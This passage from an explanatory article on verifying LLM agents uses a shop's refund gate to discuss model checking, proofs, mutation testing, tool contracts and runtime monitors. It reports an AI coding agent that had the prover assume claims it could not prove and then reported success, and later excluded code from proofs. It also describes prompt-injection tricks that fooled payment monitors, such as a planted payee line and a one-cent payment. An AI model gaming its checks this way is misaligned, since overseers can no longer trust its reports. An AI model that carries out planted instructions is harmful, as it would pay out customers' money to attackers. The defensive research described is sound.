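where w is 1 for "paid twice" and 0 for "settled". A list that allows only checks has a worst case of 3.2% and meets the requirement. A list that allows both actions has w = max(0.10, 0.02 + 0.38w) = 10%, so it fails. Some strategies within the second list are fine. Checking twice and then sending again gives 4.2%, for example, but checking only once first gives 5.8%, and the list permits that too.

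When the worst case meets the requirement, the bound holds however the language model chooses among the allowed actions, as long as the probabilities in the table are right. The model may choose at random, take earlier steps into account or follow instructions hidden in a customer's note.

The shop needs a second requirement, such as settling at least 95% of requests. If the first list also allowed the agent to do nothing, the worst-case rate of paying twice would stay at 3.2%, but the worst-case rate of settling requests would fall from 96.8% to 0 because the agent could wait forever.

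The share of states in which a policy picks the right action is a poor predictor of the probability that it meets a requirement. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small neural networks that drive a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, yet it met the requirement with probability 1. After the language model corrected it using a list of optimal actions, the network picked an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. The taxi visits few of the 6,880 states, and one bad choice in a state it does visit can be enough to violate the requirement. A further correction, based on the computed probability, raised that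 probability back to 1.

### Rule lists written by a language model

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case checking to rule lists that a language model writes. In the main test, an agent on a grid must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The agent must reach each goal, and reach the goals in the right order, with probability at least 0.8. It must also avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

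A typical rule allows any move that brings the agent closer to the next goal, doesn't hit a wall and can't make the agent slip into the obstacle's path. The agent follows the first rule that allows at least one move, and if no rule does, it may make any move. Conditions can't contain numbers other than 0 and 1, which keeps the language model from memorizing positions on a particular map.

PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then removes the moves that the rules block and computes a lower and an upper bound on the worst case for each requirement. The system accepts the list of rules for a map only if the less favourable bound for each requirement meets its threshold.

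If a rule list fails, the language model receives feedback listing the states where runs most often go wrong, the rule that decided the move there, and the immediate risk of each move. One early list had a worst-case probability of 0.187 of avoiding the obstacle, below the required 0.7. The feedback identified a state in which a rule allowed only a downward move that had a 15% chance of slipping into the obstacle. The language model added the condition "not risky" to that rule, which removed such moves wherever the rule applied. The feedback always leaves out the best move because the model might hard-code it.

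Arya and colleagues also describe a case in which a stored rule list narrowly fails on a new map. Its worst-case probability of reaching the second goal before the third is 0.793, below the required 0.8, and no other stored list passes. The system then has the language model write a new list, using this map and three of the old list's training maps. The new list's worst-case probability is 0.822, so the system deploys it and stores it for later use.

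With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the language model, PRISM verified the rule lists on 91.3% of new maps with randomly placed obstacles and on 89.4% of new maps that follow a layout pattern. The best baseline, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, reached 77.0% and 60.2%. Feedback accounts for much of PRISM's performance. When the language model started each attempt afresh, without feedback but with the same limit on attempts, it reached 77.0% on the random maps. The vocabulary, which people wrote and which includes terms such as "closer" and "risky", also contributed a great deal. Decision trees that used only raw positions passed on 1.2% of the random maps, while trees that used the vocabulary passed on 57.7%.

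Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds. Computing a strategy for the map from scratch with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long. Writing a new list took a median of 808 seconds, longer than computing a strategy at every map size timed, so a list saves time only if it is reused. For maps of 14 × 14 squares, it took three maps for a new list to save time overall.

### A guarantee for each map

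The rule lists still fail on about one new map in ten, and success on the training maps doesn't predict which:

| Benchmark | Training instances verified | New test instances verified |
|---|---|---|
| Maps with random obstacles | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Maps with a layout pattern | 100% | 89.4% |
| Pac-Man | 100% | 0% |
| Mars rover | 100% | 100% |

In the Pac-Man benchmark, the probability of being caught by a ghost must be at most 0.56. The language model wrote rules for games of length 14 to 18, and none of them met this limit in games longer than 20. The limit is strict, since even perfect play beats it by only 0.009 at length 50. Longer games can also require different play. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which introduced the method behind the decision trees, notes that a policy for avoiding a crash over K steps gives no information about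 how to stay safe for longer. In the Mars rover benchmark, the best actions hardly change between instances, so the rules carried over perfectly from one instance to another.

A figure such as 91.3% describes how well the method tends to work, much like an error rate estimated from test cases. The guarantee applies only to the maps that PRISM has checked. Arya and colleagues' system therefore checks its rule lists before every run and postpones the run if none passes. Over 36 runs on a mix of maps, the stored lists covered 30 or 31, depending on the starting library, and newly written lists covered most of the rest. One or two runs remained uncovered, although a suitable strategy existed for each.

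### Proofs that cover every instance

For the pending refund, a little algebra replaces separate checks. If each status check settles the request with probability s and ends in a double payment with probability h, an agent that always checks pays twice with probability

$$\frac{h}{h + s}$$

This is at most 5% exactly when s ≥ 19h. The proof covers every payment provider that fits the three states, whatever its numbers. Maps of different shapes and sizes have no such simple formula. Some methods find strategies that work for a whole family of Markov decision processes, but Arya and colleagues point out that these methods assume every member has the same states.

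Researchers have got further with problems in which every action has a certain result. In generalized planning, the aim is a single policy that solves every problem of a kind, whatever its size. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, state exactly when a policy π solves a class Q of such problems:

$$\pi \text{ solves } Q \iff \pi \text{ is closed, safe and acyclic on every problem in } Q$$

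- Closed means that the policy always offers a next step in any state it can reach where the goal is unmet but still achievable.
- Safe means that the policy never reaches a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal.
- Acyclic means that the policy can't go on forever.

If a policy is closed, safe and acyclic, every run reaches the goal. An acyclic run must stop somewhere, and it can't stop partway because the policy is closed or in a dead end because the policy is safe, so it stops at the goal. If any of the three conditions fails, some run never reaches the goal.

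Bonet and Geffner give the example of a robot uncovering a block buried in a stack. If the robot's hand is empty, the policy picks up a block from above the target. If the hand is full, it puts the block down somewhere that isn't above the target. The policy is closed because a buried target always has a top block to remove, and safe because the robot can always move a misplaced block again. It is acyclic because the number of blocks above the target falls with every pickup and never rises. This argument holds for any number of blocks. If the second rule let the robot put the block down anywhere, the robot could pick up the same block and put it back forever.

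Tests on small problems can't provide such an argument, because any of the three conditions may fail only in states that don't occur in small problems. In Gross's taxi example, six networks written for two jobs all completed them with probability 1. On a version with three jobs, four of the networks still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. The two-job version ends after the second job, so the taxi never has to start a third, and checking that version could not have revealed the fault. Likewise, success on three jobs doesn't prove success on four.

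Bonet and Geffner's learning algorithm guarantees that its policies are acyclic on problems of any size. It orders the quantities in the rules so that each must eventually stop changing once the earlier ones have. But the algorithm tests whether a policy is closed and safe only on the training problems, and someone has to analyse the policy by hand to extend the result to the whole class. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), a language model writes a function that guides a planner and receives a counterexample whenever the function lacks a required property, but this check also covers only a set of training tasks.

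Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had GPT-5.6-Sol write the general argument itself. For each of 13 standard planning problems, it wrote a program that produces plans, then a proof in Lean of

$$\forall s, g:\ \text{Valid}(s, g) \Rightarrow \text{the plan for } (s, g) \text{ can run from } s \text{ and reaches } g$$

where s is the starting state and g is the goal. In one problem, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate and must tighten all the loose nuts there. Each spanner works only once, so leaving one behind can create a dead end. The plan is to pick up every spanner on the way. "Valid" includes the condition that there are at least as many spanners as nuts, since otherwise no plan could work and the theorem would be false.

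The language model found a proof for 12 of the 13 problems, taking between 9 and 54 minutes for each program and proof. People supplied the conditions for validity, useful invariants and an outline of a strategy. For the remaining problem, about transport, the program solved every easy and medium test from a planning competition, but the model couldn't complete the proof. The program may well be correct, since researchers had proved by hand that an earlier program for the same problem was correct.

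These proofs don't apply directly to the shop's payments, because the results of payments are uncertain. A rule that always checks the status isn't even acyclic, since the provider could answer "pending" forever. The probability of that is zero, so it can be ignored in a probabilistic proof, but not in a proof that every run ends.

### Model checking a language model's own choices

Some agents have no written rules for choosing actions and instead query a language model at each step. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, check such an agent by querying the language model about every state the agent can reach. Their program describes the starting state in a prompt, turns the answer into an action, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. When the program finds no more new states,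 the model checker Storm computes the probability of harm.

Five small open-weight models were tested on simple games. In one, the player crosses slippery ice, and four of the models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth model met the safety requirement because it never fell in, but it reached only four squares and never got to the goal, which is six moves from the start.

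Generating the language models' answers took most of the time. One model that reasons at length took 15,276 seconds, over four hours, for 17 states. In a stock-trading game, the same model hadn't finished after five hours, while the trained policy's 130 states took less than a second.

The agents' scores are out of date, because newer models in Gross's later experiments wrote networks that reached the best possible probability in all 18 runs, including those on the same icy grid. Having the language model write a policy once also avoids most of the calls to it, since these runs needed between one and eight on average.

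The proof covers a narrower kind of agent than most businesses use. The language model must be memoryless, meaning it sees only the current state and none of the earlier conversation. Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. The result applies to that combination of model, prompt and seed, so a reworded prompt would require a new check. A shop's agent reads whole conversations, so each state would have to include every message so far. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied this kind of probabilistic model checking to the plans of language-model agents.

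### Large and learned models

Even without conversations, the number of states grows quickly. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's game about picking fruit before a raven arrives in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. A small version with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game with four kinds has about 22,500. Restricting the agent helps because the model checker can skip states that the rules make unreachable. Arya and colleagues couldn't build the full model for Pac-Man games of length 100, but they could check the part that their rule lists allow, which had 14.1 million states. If even that part is too large, simulated runs can estimate the probability but not prove it.

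The shop also needs a source for the probabilities, and small errors in them can greatly change the result. In the fruit game, perfect play wins with probability 0.63 if each face of the die has probability 1/6. When Volk and colleagues let each of these probabilities vary by 1/36 in either direction, the best achievable chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. A model checker can take such intervals as input and compute the result for the least favourable values.

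Suppose the shop estimated its 2% risk from 100 status checks, two of which ended in a double payment. A standard 95% interval for this risk runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, an agent that always checks would pay twice in more than 10% of cases, so these data can't show that the agent meets the 5% requirement.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways of estimating the probabilities. All three approach the true values as data accumulates, but only one provides a statistical guarantee from a finite amount of data. Estimating each probability separately can also make the intervals wider than necessary. When several probabilities depend on one hidden quantity, such as how often the payment provider has an outage, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker use that connection to get much tighter estimates (*Robust Parameter Learning for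 Uncertain MDPs*, 2026).

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that a learned model may also lack a possible outcome because it never came up in the data. By the formula for clean test runs, a 2% risk has a 13% chance of never showing up in 100 checks. If that happened and the shop built its model from the outcomes it had seen, the model would contain no route from checking to paying twice. A model checker would then correctly compute that an agent that always checks never pays twice in the model, but this would be false of the real shop.

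An agent that searches for the best strategy can make such gaps more dangerous, because a risk missing from the model makes an action look better than it is. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that learns a model of a warehouse mostly from data collected in the main corridor. A rarely used shortcut looks fast and safe in the model because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange argues that the verifier should mark such a route as uncertified. In the shop, staff could handle refunds pending with a new payment provider until there is enough data to fill in the table.

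## Checking what a proof takes for granted

Call the corrected refund rule R₂. It agrees with P on all 1,464,000 possible records, so more tests of its verdicts on those records would be pointless. The shop can still pay out wrongly in any of these ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| P misreads the policy | P limits each refund, but the managers meant each order | Every proof succeeds, and a member collects 400 dollars twice on one order | Managers label cases without seeing P |
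| A fact is false | A language model reads "it should be here by now" and records the order as delivered | The verdict fits the record, but the record disagrees with the carrier | Compare a sample of records with their sources |
| A tool breaks its contract | The payment tool pays, then reports a timeout, and the agent pays again | The agent's log shows one success and the provider's ledger shows two payments | Read the ledger after each call |
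| An action bypasses the gate | The agent issues store credit with a tool that nobody connected to the gate | A payment has no matching decision in the gate's log | Match every payment to a decision |

### Where verified systems have failed

Experience with verified software suggests that faults do collect in places like these. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several machines. Each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

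| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients (the "shim layer") | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs and found none in the verified systems. They counted 12 confirmed protocol bugs in one year of reports for four unverified systems. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but finding none is still impressive. The 16 bugs they did find were in parts that typically have only a few hundred lines of code.

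*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports the same pattern for a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. None of the problems found were in the verified parts, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. Most of the problems were in the last stage, which prints the instructions.

### Planting errors to test a specification

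A proof compares a rule with its specification, so it succeeds even if the specification requires too little. Mutation testing can reveal this. A tester deliberately adds an error to the program and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds on the altered program, called a mutant, the specification permits the error.

R₂ has the same formula as P. One mutant leaves out the clause about members:

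$$M = \text{delivered} \wedge \text{days} \le 30 \wedge \text{amount} \le 200$$

Suppose the shop's contract for the gate states only that it may allow a refund if P does:

$$v = \text{allow} \Rightarrow P(x)$$

The solver searches for a record that M allows and P forbids. It finds none, because M's conditions are stricter than P's, so the mutant passes. But M blocks a member's 350-dollar refund on day 12, which P allows, and it disagrees with P on 31 × 300 = 9,300 records in total. The mutant passes because the contract doesn't require the gate to allow members' refunds above 200 dollars, or any refund at all. Once the shop adds the converse, P(x) ⇒ v = allow, the solver returns a counterexample such as the 350-dollar refund, and the mutant fails.

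Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. Replacing "days ≤ 30" with "days < 31" changes nothing when days are whole numbers, so no specification could reject that mutant. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore certifies a specification as weak only if it finds a different implementation that still passes the proof and a permitted input on which its output differs from the original's. By this standard, M and the 350-dollar refund would show that the one-sided contract is weak.

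Fonseca and colleagues found a serious gap this way in IronFleet, one of the three verified systems. They changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards repeated requests, and the proof still succeeded. In a payment system, a request that the network delivered twice could then cause two payments. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include this protection, and added a comment saying so. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool that makes random changes, which needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to find such a gap, depending on the function.

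*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied the idea more widely, with 40 kinds of mutation and 794 Dafny programs. A manual review of some of the surviving mutants found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

Mutation testing can miss a misunderstanding of the policy. The two-sided contract rejects every mutant that changes a verdict, so P gets a perfect score even if the managers meant the 500-dollar limit to apply to the total refunded on each order. No mutant can implement their reading, because the record has no field for earlier refunds on the order. To find this error, someone who knows the policy has to label cases without looking at P, including sequences such as two 400-dollar refunds on one order.

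### Specifications written by language models

A tester can also plant errors in a program's outputs, which avoids running a new proof for each error. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a program on an input, records the output and replaces it with a wrong one. A good specification should reject the wrong output for that input. For example, a program that finds the largest number in the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 returns 5. The specification "the result is at least as large as every number in the list" rejects a wrong output of 3 but accepts 14 and 100. To reject those, it must also require that the result appear in the list.

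Published specifications can also be weak in this way. One program in their data searches a list for a matching item and reports whether it found one. Its specification required only that a matching item exist whenever the program reports success, so a program that always reports failure would satisfy it, just as a gate that blocks every refund satisfies the one-sided contract. The specification rejected only 2 of 8 false outputs.

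Huang and colleagues tested language models on 232 programs based on contest problems. GPT-5.1's specifications passed verification in 11.1% of single attempts and rejected 19.6% of the false outputs. A far smaller model, trained to write specifications that reject false outputs, scored 10.4% and 24.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained the model without the reward for passing verification. Its specifications then rejected more false outputs, but fewer passed verification than before this training.

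These scores measure how closely a specification fits the program, which may itself be wrong. For example, the original rule R allows the member's 750-dollar refund, so "block" counts as the false output and a specification gains a point for rejecting it. P correctly requires "block", so it would lose that point. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot reveal an intention that is missing from the code.

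Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write specifications for 164 short programming problems in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant. A specification passed if it accepted every correct case (about 756 per problem) and none of the 10 wrong ones, which came from deliberately altered versions of a reference program. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems (28.05%). GPT-5 passed on 25, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 2 (1.22%).

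The newest of the six models date from late 2025, and the test probably understates what these models could do. It counted a specification as accepting a case only if a language model could prove that it did. When the researchers ran the same check on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, the best model completed every proof for only 30.49% of the problems. A failed proof can therefore mean that the specification is bad or that the prover is weak. Many other failures were syntax errors, which affected 22% of Gemini's specifications and 92% of DeepSeek's.

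Every specification that accepted all the correct cases also passed the check on wrong cases. That is encouraging, but the check was lenient, because Yang and colleagues accepted a language model's judgment that a specification rejected a wrong case without asking for a proof. The shop will notice a syntax error or a failed proof anyway, but it could miss a weak specification, which makes the proof easier. Mutants are therefore worth running whenever a model has written the specification.

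### Defects in software that passed every proof

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes AI coding agents that wrote encryption and networking software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The software has about 77,700 lines, and the prover confirmed all 49,280 formulas that its proofs required. It still contained defects:

| Defect | Why the proofs succeeded | What revealed it |
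|---|---|---|
| An encoding routine always used two bits per number, which is right only for the smallest version of the encryption scheme | They covered crashes and memory errors, not the result | Official test values for the larger versions |
| The code for secure remote logins (SSH) combined two inputs to a key in the wrong order | Nobody had specified the order | A connection to OpenSSH, an independent program |
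| The agent told the prover to assume claims that it couldn't prove, then reported success | A prover accepts whatever it is told to assume | Human review |

Ordinary tests nearly missed the first two as well. The encoding routine passed the official tests for the smallest version. The login code completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, because that step doesn't use the faulty keys, but it failed on the first encrypted message.

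For both of these modules, Philipp had proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow. A full specification might have caught the defects, unless the agent had put the same misreading into it. The agent could also have put that misreading into its own tests, which Philipp did not separately audit. OpenSSH was a better check because other people had written it from the same standard. If the shop's staff decided refunds by hand before it started using the agent, replaying those cases provides a similar check, because it compares P with the decisions of people who never read P.

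The third defect recurred in another form after Philipp forbade the agent to add assumptions to make failing proofs pass. The agent began excluding code from the proof instead. An automatic ban on exclusions wouldn't work, because some code, such as network connection handling, has to stay outside the proof. A reviewer therefore needs the list of assumptions and exclusions along with the prover's result.

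### Where the facts come from

The proof about R₂ starts from a finished record. Let f(w) be the record that truly describes a situation w, and e(w) the record that the gate receives. The shop needs

$$R_2(e(w)) = P(f(w))$$

but the proof establishes only

$$R_2(e(w)) = P(e(w))$$

If a language model has filled in "delivered" for a parcel that is still in a depot, R₂ allows a refund that P would forbid on the true record. The solver has made no mistake, so a stronger one wouldn't help.

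One remedy is to restrict where the gate gets its facts, as Yu and colleagues do by ignoring the agent's own claims. If a planted email leads the agent to claim that the user has approved a transfer, repeating the claim doesn't change the facts the gate uses.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) accepts a customer's message as evidence of their own choices and consent, but requires a tool result for any eligibility condition. The shop's customer could therefore confirm a 150-dollar refund in a message, but the agent would need a tool result to establish that the customer is a member.

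Sankar and colleagues' system reads the facts from the company's own database just before each decision. A customer's confirmation is valid once, for one exact proposal, and only while the relevant data stay unchanged. The system's gate also blocks an action if a fact it needs is missing. Without this check, if a rule allows refunds on orders that are "not already refunded" and the refund status fails to load, a program might treat the missing value as "no" and issue the refund.

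Strict sources also block some legitimate work, as in the workplace chat tests. For example, when a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, Yu and colleagues' gate blocks the payment because the payee's account number appears only in the file.

The gate must also check that a tool result is genuine. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested a rule that flags payments to unknown payees, where "known" meant that the payee had appeared earlier in a field for senders or recipients. The researchers planted one line in the trace, formatted like such a field, with the attacker's account in it. This cleared 94% of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. They then required the payee to appear in the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually made:

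$$\text{known}(p) \leftrightarrow \text{at some earlier point: lookup}(t) \text{, answered by result}(t, p)$$

The planted line was not a response to any lookup, so it no longer cleared any runs, and the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before. The defence fails if an attacker controls the tool itself. It might also fail if the attacker first sends the customer one cent, because the attacker's account would then appear in the genuine payment history.

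In another design, a language model extracts the facts and a solver does only the reasoning. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to judge an agent's finished work. Its example is a trip to Paris with a budget of 800 dollars, where the hotel stay must start on the day the flight arrives. The language model extracts the total cost (750 dollars), the arrival date (March 16) and the check-in date (March 15). The solver then confirms that the trip is within budget but breaks the date rule.

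With Claude Opus 4.5 extracting the facts, this system agreed with the reference verdicts in 72% to 84% of cases on an agent safety benchmark, depending on which agent it judged. The same model judging without a solver agreed in 53% to 72% of cases. Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, set the reference verdicts by vote, so neither range measures true accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues trace the remaining errors mainly to splitting the request into conditions and extracting the facts, two steps that the solver does not check. If each of ten independent facts has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 82%.

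They also argue that the proof itself matters, because a judge that wrote its checks in Python did worse. But once the facts are fixed, a correct Python script and a solver both find that 750 is at most 800. The proof-based judge's advantage probably comes largely from splitting the request into small questions, or from avoiding bugs in the scripts.

The shop should therefore use a language model only for facts its databases don't contain, such as whether a customer describes a lamp as broken. Staff can label a sample of messages to estimate the model's error rate on those facts, as they would for any other untested component.

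### Tools that break their contracts

A tool contract states what must be true before a tool is called and what the tool guarantees afterward. The contract for the shop's payment tool might guarantee that a reply of "paid" means the customer received exactly the approved amount, once. Any proof about running totals relies on this guarantee.

Many of the shim-layer bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from broken assumptions of this kind. One system assumed that the network never duplicates a message, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. Another assumed that it had no saved data whenever it failed to open them, so after a temporary error it answered as if nothing had happened before the restart. The refund gate could fail in the same way if the request for the order's running total fails and the program substitutes 0. R₂ and a proven cap would then together approve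 another full refund.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes monitors that check each contract after the call. The monitor reads the resulting state and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It changes nothing, so it can safely run again. After a 150-dollar refund, for instance, it would look in the provider's ledger:

- If the ledger shows one payment of 150 dollars to the right customer, the result is "true".
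- If the provider reports that it rejected the payment, the result is "false", and the agent may try again.
- If no payment appears yet, the result is "unknown", and the monitor should wait and look again.

A monitor with only two possible outputs would classify the last case as a failure, and the agent would pay twice. A monitor that checks only for a new ledger entry will wrongly accept a payment of 1,500 dollars.

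The gate also has to work correctly while the answer is unknown. Sankar and colleagues' gate records an approved call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action in the meantime. The shop can likewise add a refund to the order's total as soon as the gate approves it and subtract it only if the provider confirms that the payment failed.

*ToolGate* (2026) updates the agent's picture of the world only if a tool's result meets the contract. This keeps one bad result from corrupting later decisions, but it can't recover money that has already been sent. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares a tool's description with its observed effects to catch problems earlier, such as undeclared network traffic or silent changes to data. A separate policy then determines whether to reject the tool, restrict it or only warn.

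### Actions that never reach the gate

The shop needs a full record of the gate's decisions to find actions that bypass the gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends placing a checkpoint between the agent and every tool and recording each decision there. The shop can then compare the provider's payments with the gate's approvals every day. Any payment without an approval shows that payments can bypass the gate.

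That comparison finds a bypass only after someone has used it. To find one sooner, a tester can log in with the agent's permissions and try to pay a refund through the command line, the provider's website and every other tool. All these attempts should fail, and the simplest way to ensure that is to give only the gate the payment password.

General-purpose tools are the hardest to cover, because a single command can do almost anything. Sankar and colleagues' gate blocks calls whose effects it can't model. In one set of simulated attacks, such calls made up 13% of those it blocked.

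An agent can cause harm without calling a tool. Yu and colleagues report an attack that succeeded in a travel setting because its goal was only to make the agent write something. The shop's agent could promise a customer 750 dollars in a chat message, and a gate that checks only tool calls would not block the message.

### What a monitor can learn from a trace

Assumptions can also fail long after the proof. Runtime verification checks a formal property against the trace, either while the agent works, as Soteria's monitor does, or afterwards. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested this on recorded runs from the benchmarks AgentDojo and STAC. It used five general rules, each requiring an approval before some kind of risky action. For payments, the rule amounts to

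$$\forall i:\ \text{payment}_i \Rightarrow \exists j < i:\ \text{approval}_j$$

The monitor flagged 347 of 483 STAC attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%). It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), far too many for a gate that blocks whatever the monitor flags.

The main reason was that the data contained almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains one, because the user writes only a single message at the start. Every payment therefore breaks the rule, and a simple list of risky actions would have produced the same results. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 attacks include an approval before the harmful step. By contrast, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded customer-service conversations from τ-bench contain explicit permission before a change, so ordinary agent logs can support such rules.

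Three separately developed programs, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same 347 attacks, so a better monitor would not have helped. More informative traces did help. In the banking runs, the rule about unknown payees cut false alarms from 44% to 24% compared with flagging every payment, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the same improvement appeared in a pooled set of 700.

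The monitor also has to classify each tool call correctly. An early version counted any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, including unrelated tools for the chat service Slack. Fixing this and one similar error raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

The researchers recommend recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and how far to trust the source. The shop would need most of these to check its rules. For example, it would need to know which approval each refund used to tell whether one approval covered two refunds, and it would need the time of each refund to enforce a daily cap.

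### Testing after the proof

The proof tool also needs testing. IronFleet's build program reported success whenever the prover crashed, even for a program containing a false claim. An incompatible library could cause the crash, and the user saw no warning. The shop can guard against this by running the original rule R through the same proof script after every change. Because R is unsound, a report of success would mean the script is broken.

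Fonseca and colleagues turned their findings into a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The tools leave the verified code alone and disrupt what surrounds it by duplicating and reordering network messages, interrupting writes to disk and returning false system errors. The equivalent for the shop is a simulated payment provider that pays and then reports a timeout, updates its ledger late or returns an error instead of a total.

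The shop therefore still needs tests after a proof, but it should test different things. Instead of trying thousands of refund records, staff can label difficult policy cases, compare extracted facts with their sources and look for ways around the gate. The proof about R₂ remains valid as long as R₂ and P stay the same, but staff have to repeat these checks because the payment provider can change its service overnight.

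## Deciding which evidence a decision calls for

No shop can afford to screen, test, prove and monitor everything its agent does, and most actions don't need all of that. The shop can decide what an action needs by asking four questions:

1. Can the shop undo the action? If so, staff can review a sample of past actions and correct the mistakes. If not, the gate has to stop a mistake before the action runs.
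2. Can an adversary choose the input? If so, a low error rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence, because a cheat will send the requests that the rule gets wrong. The shop needs a proof that covers every case, or a hard limit on the loss.
3. How often does the agent take the action? The answer affects both the error rate that the shop can tolerate and the number of cases it has for measuring that rate.
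4. Can someone state the requirement precisely? If so, a solver or model checker may be able to prove it. If not, the shop can prove only the precise part and needs human judgment for the rest.

The third question involves some arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes an action N times a year, each mistake costs c dollars, and the shop accepts an expected loss of L dollars a year. The tolerable error rate p, and the number n of clean tests that would support it at 95% confidence, are

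$$p = \frac{L}{Nc}, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p} = \frac{3Nc}{L}$$

With 3.65 million refund requests a year, 200 dollars per mistake and an accepted expected loss of 73,000 dollars a year, the acceptable error rate p is 1 in 10,000 and the number of test cases needed, n, is 30,000. Both are the same if the agent decides once a year whether to delete a customer database, a mistake costs 10 million dollars, and the shop accepts an expected loss of 1,000 dollars a year. The shop may well have 30,000 old refund requests to test on, but nobody has 30,000 realistic cases of the database decision.

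It is often easier to change the answer to one of these questions than to collect the evidence that answer requires. For example, if the shop sends refunds in a nightly batch instead of instantly, staff have a few hours to cancel a bad one.

### Three actions compared

| | Suggest a product | Refund 200 dollars | Delete the customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the shop undo it? | Usually | Not after an instant transfer | Only with a working backup |
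| Can an adversary choose the input? | Sometimes, through product descriptions | Yes | Yes, through planted instructions |
| How often does it happen? | Millions of times a year | Thousands of times a day | Almost never |
| Is the requirement precise? | Only in part | Yes | "Never" is precise, "when appropriate" is not |
| Main evidence | Trials with real customers | Proofs about the rule and the running total, plus checks on facts and payments | Proof that the agent lacks permission, plus a practice restore |

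Nobody can write a formula for a good product suggestion, so the shop can show suggestions from two rival rules to randomly chosen customers and compare sales, returns and complaints. But the agent must also never suggest a recalled product, and that requirement is precise. If a recalled heater starts a fire, the shop can't undo the harm. A filter that checks each suggestion against the recall list takes a few lines of code and is easy to prove correct. The four questions therefore apply to each requirement separately, and one action can need several kinds of evidence.

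For the 200-dollar refund, even the faulty rule R gives the right verdict on every record. R lacks the limit for members, but at exactly 200 dollars both R and P reduce to "delivered and at most 30 days ago". The shop is more likely to lose money because the agent pays the 200 dollars ten times, or because the order is wrongly recorded as delivered, so the proof about the running total and the checks on delivery data matter most. The shop should still prove that its rule matches P, because it will also apply that rule to the 750-dollar request.

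A customer service agent has no reason to delete the customer database, so the shop should remove its permission to do so rather than try to learn a rule for when deletion is acceptable. The evidence is then a check of the agent's access rights and a test showing that the agent can't delete a copy of the database. If another agent must delete databases, the shop can require approval from two employees and keep a backup. Staff should practise restoring that backup, because until someone has restored it, nobody knows whether the deletion is reversible.

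### The case for quantitative guarantees

Researchers disagree about how far proofs can extend beyond small rules like these. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in high-stakes roles need quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that anyone can check. In the refund gate, a tiny example, the possible records and tool contracts are the world model, P is the specification and the solver is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the screening of DNA orders.

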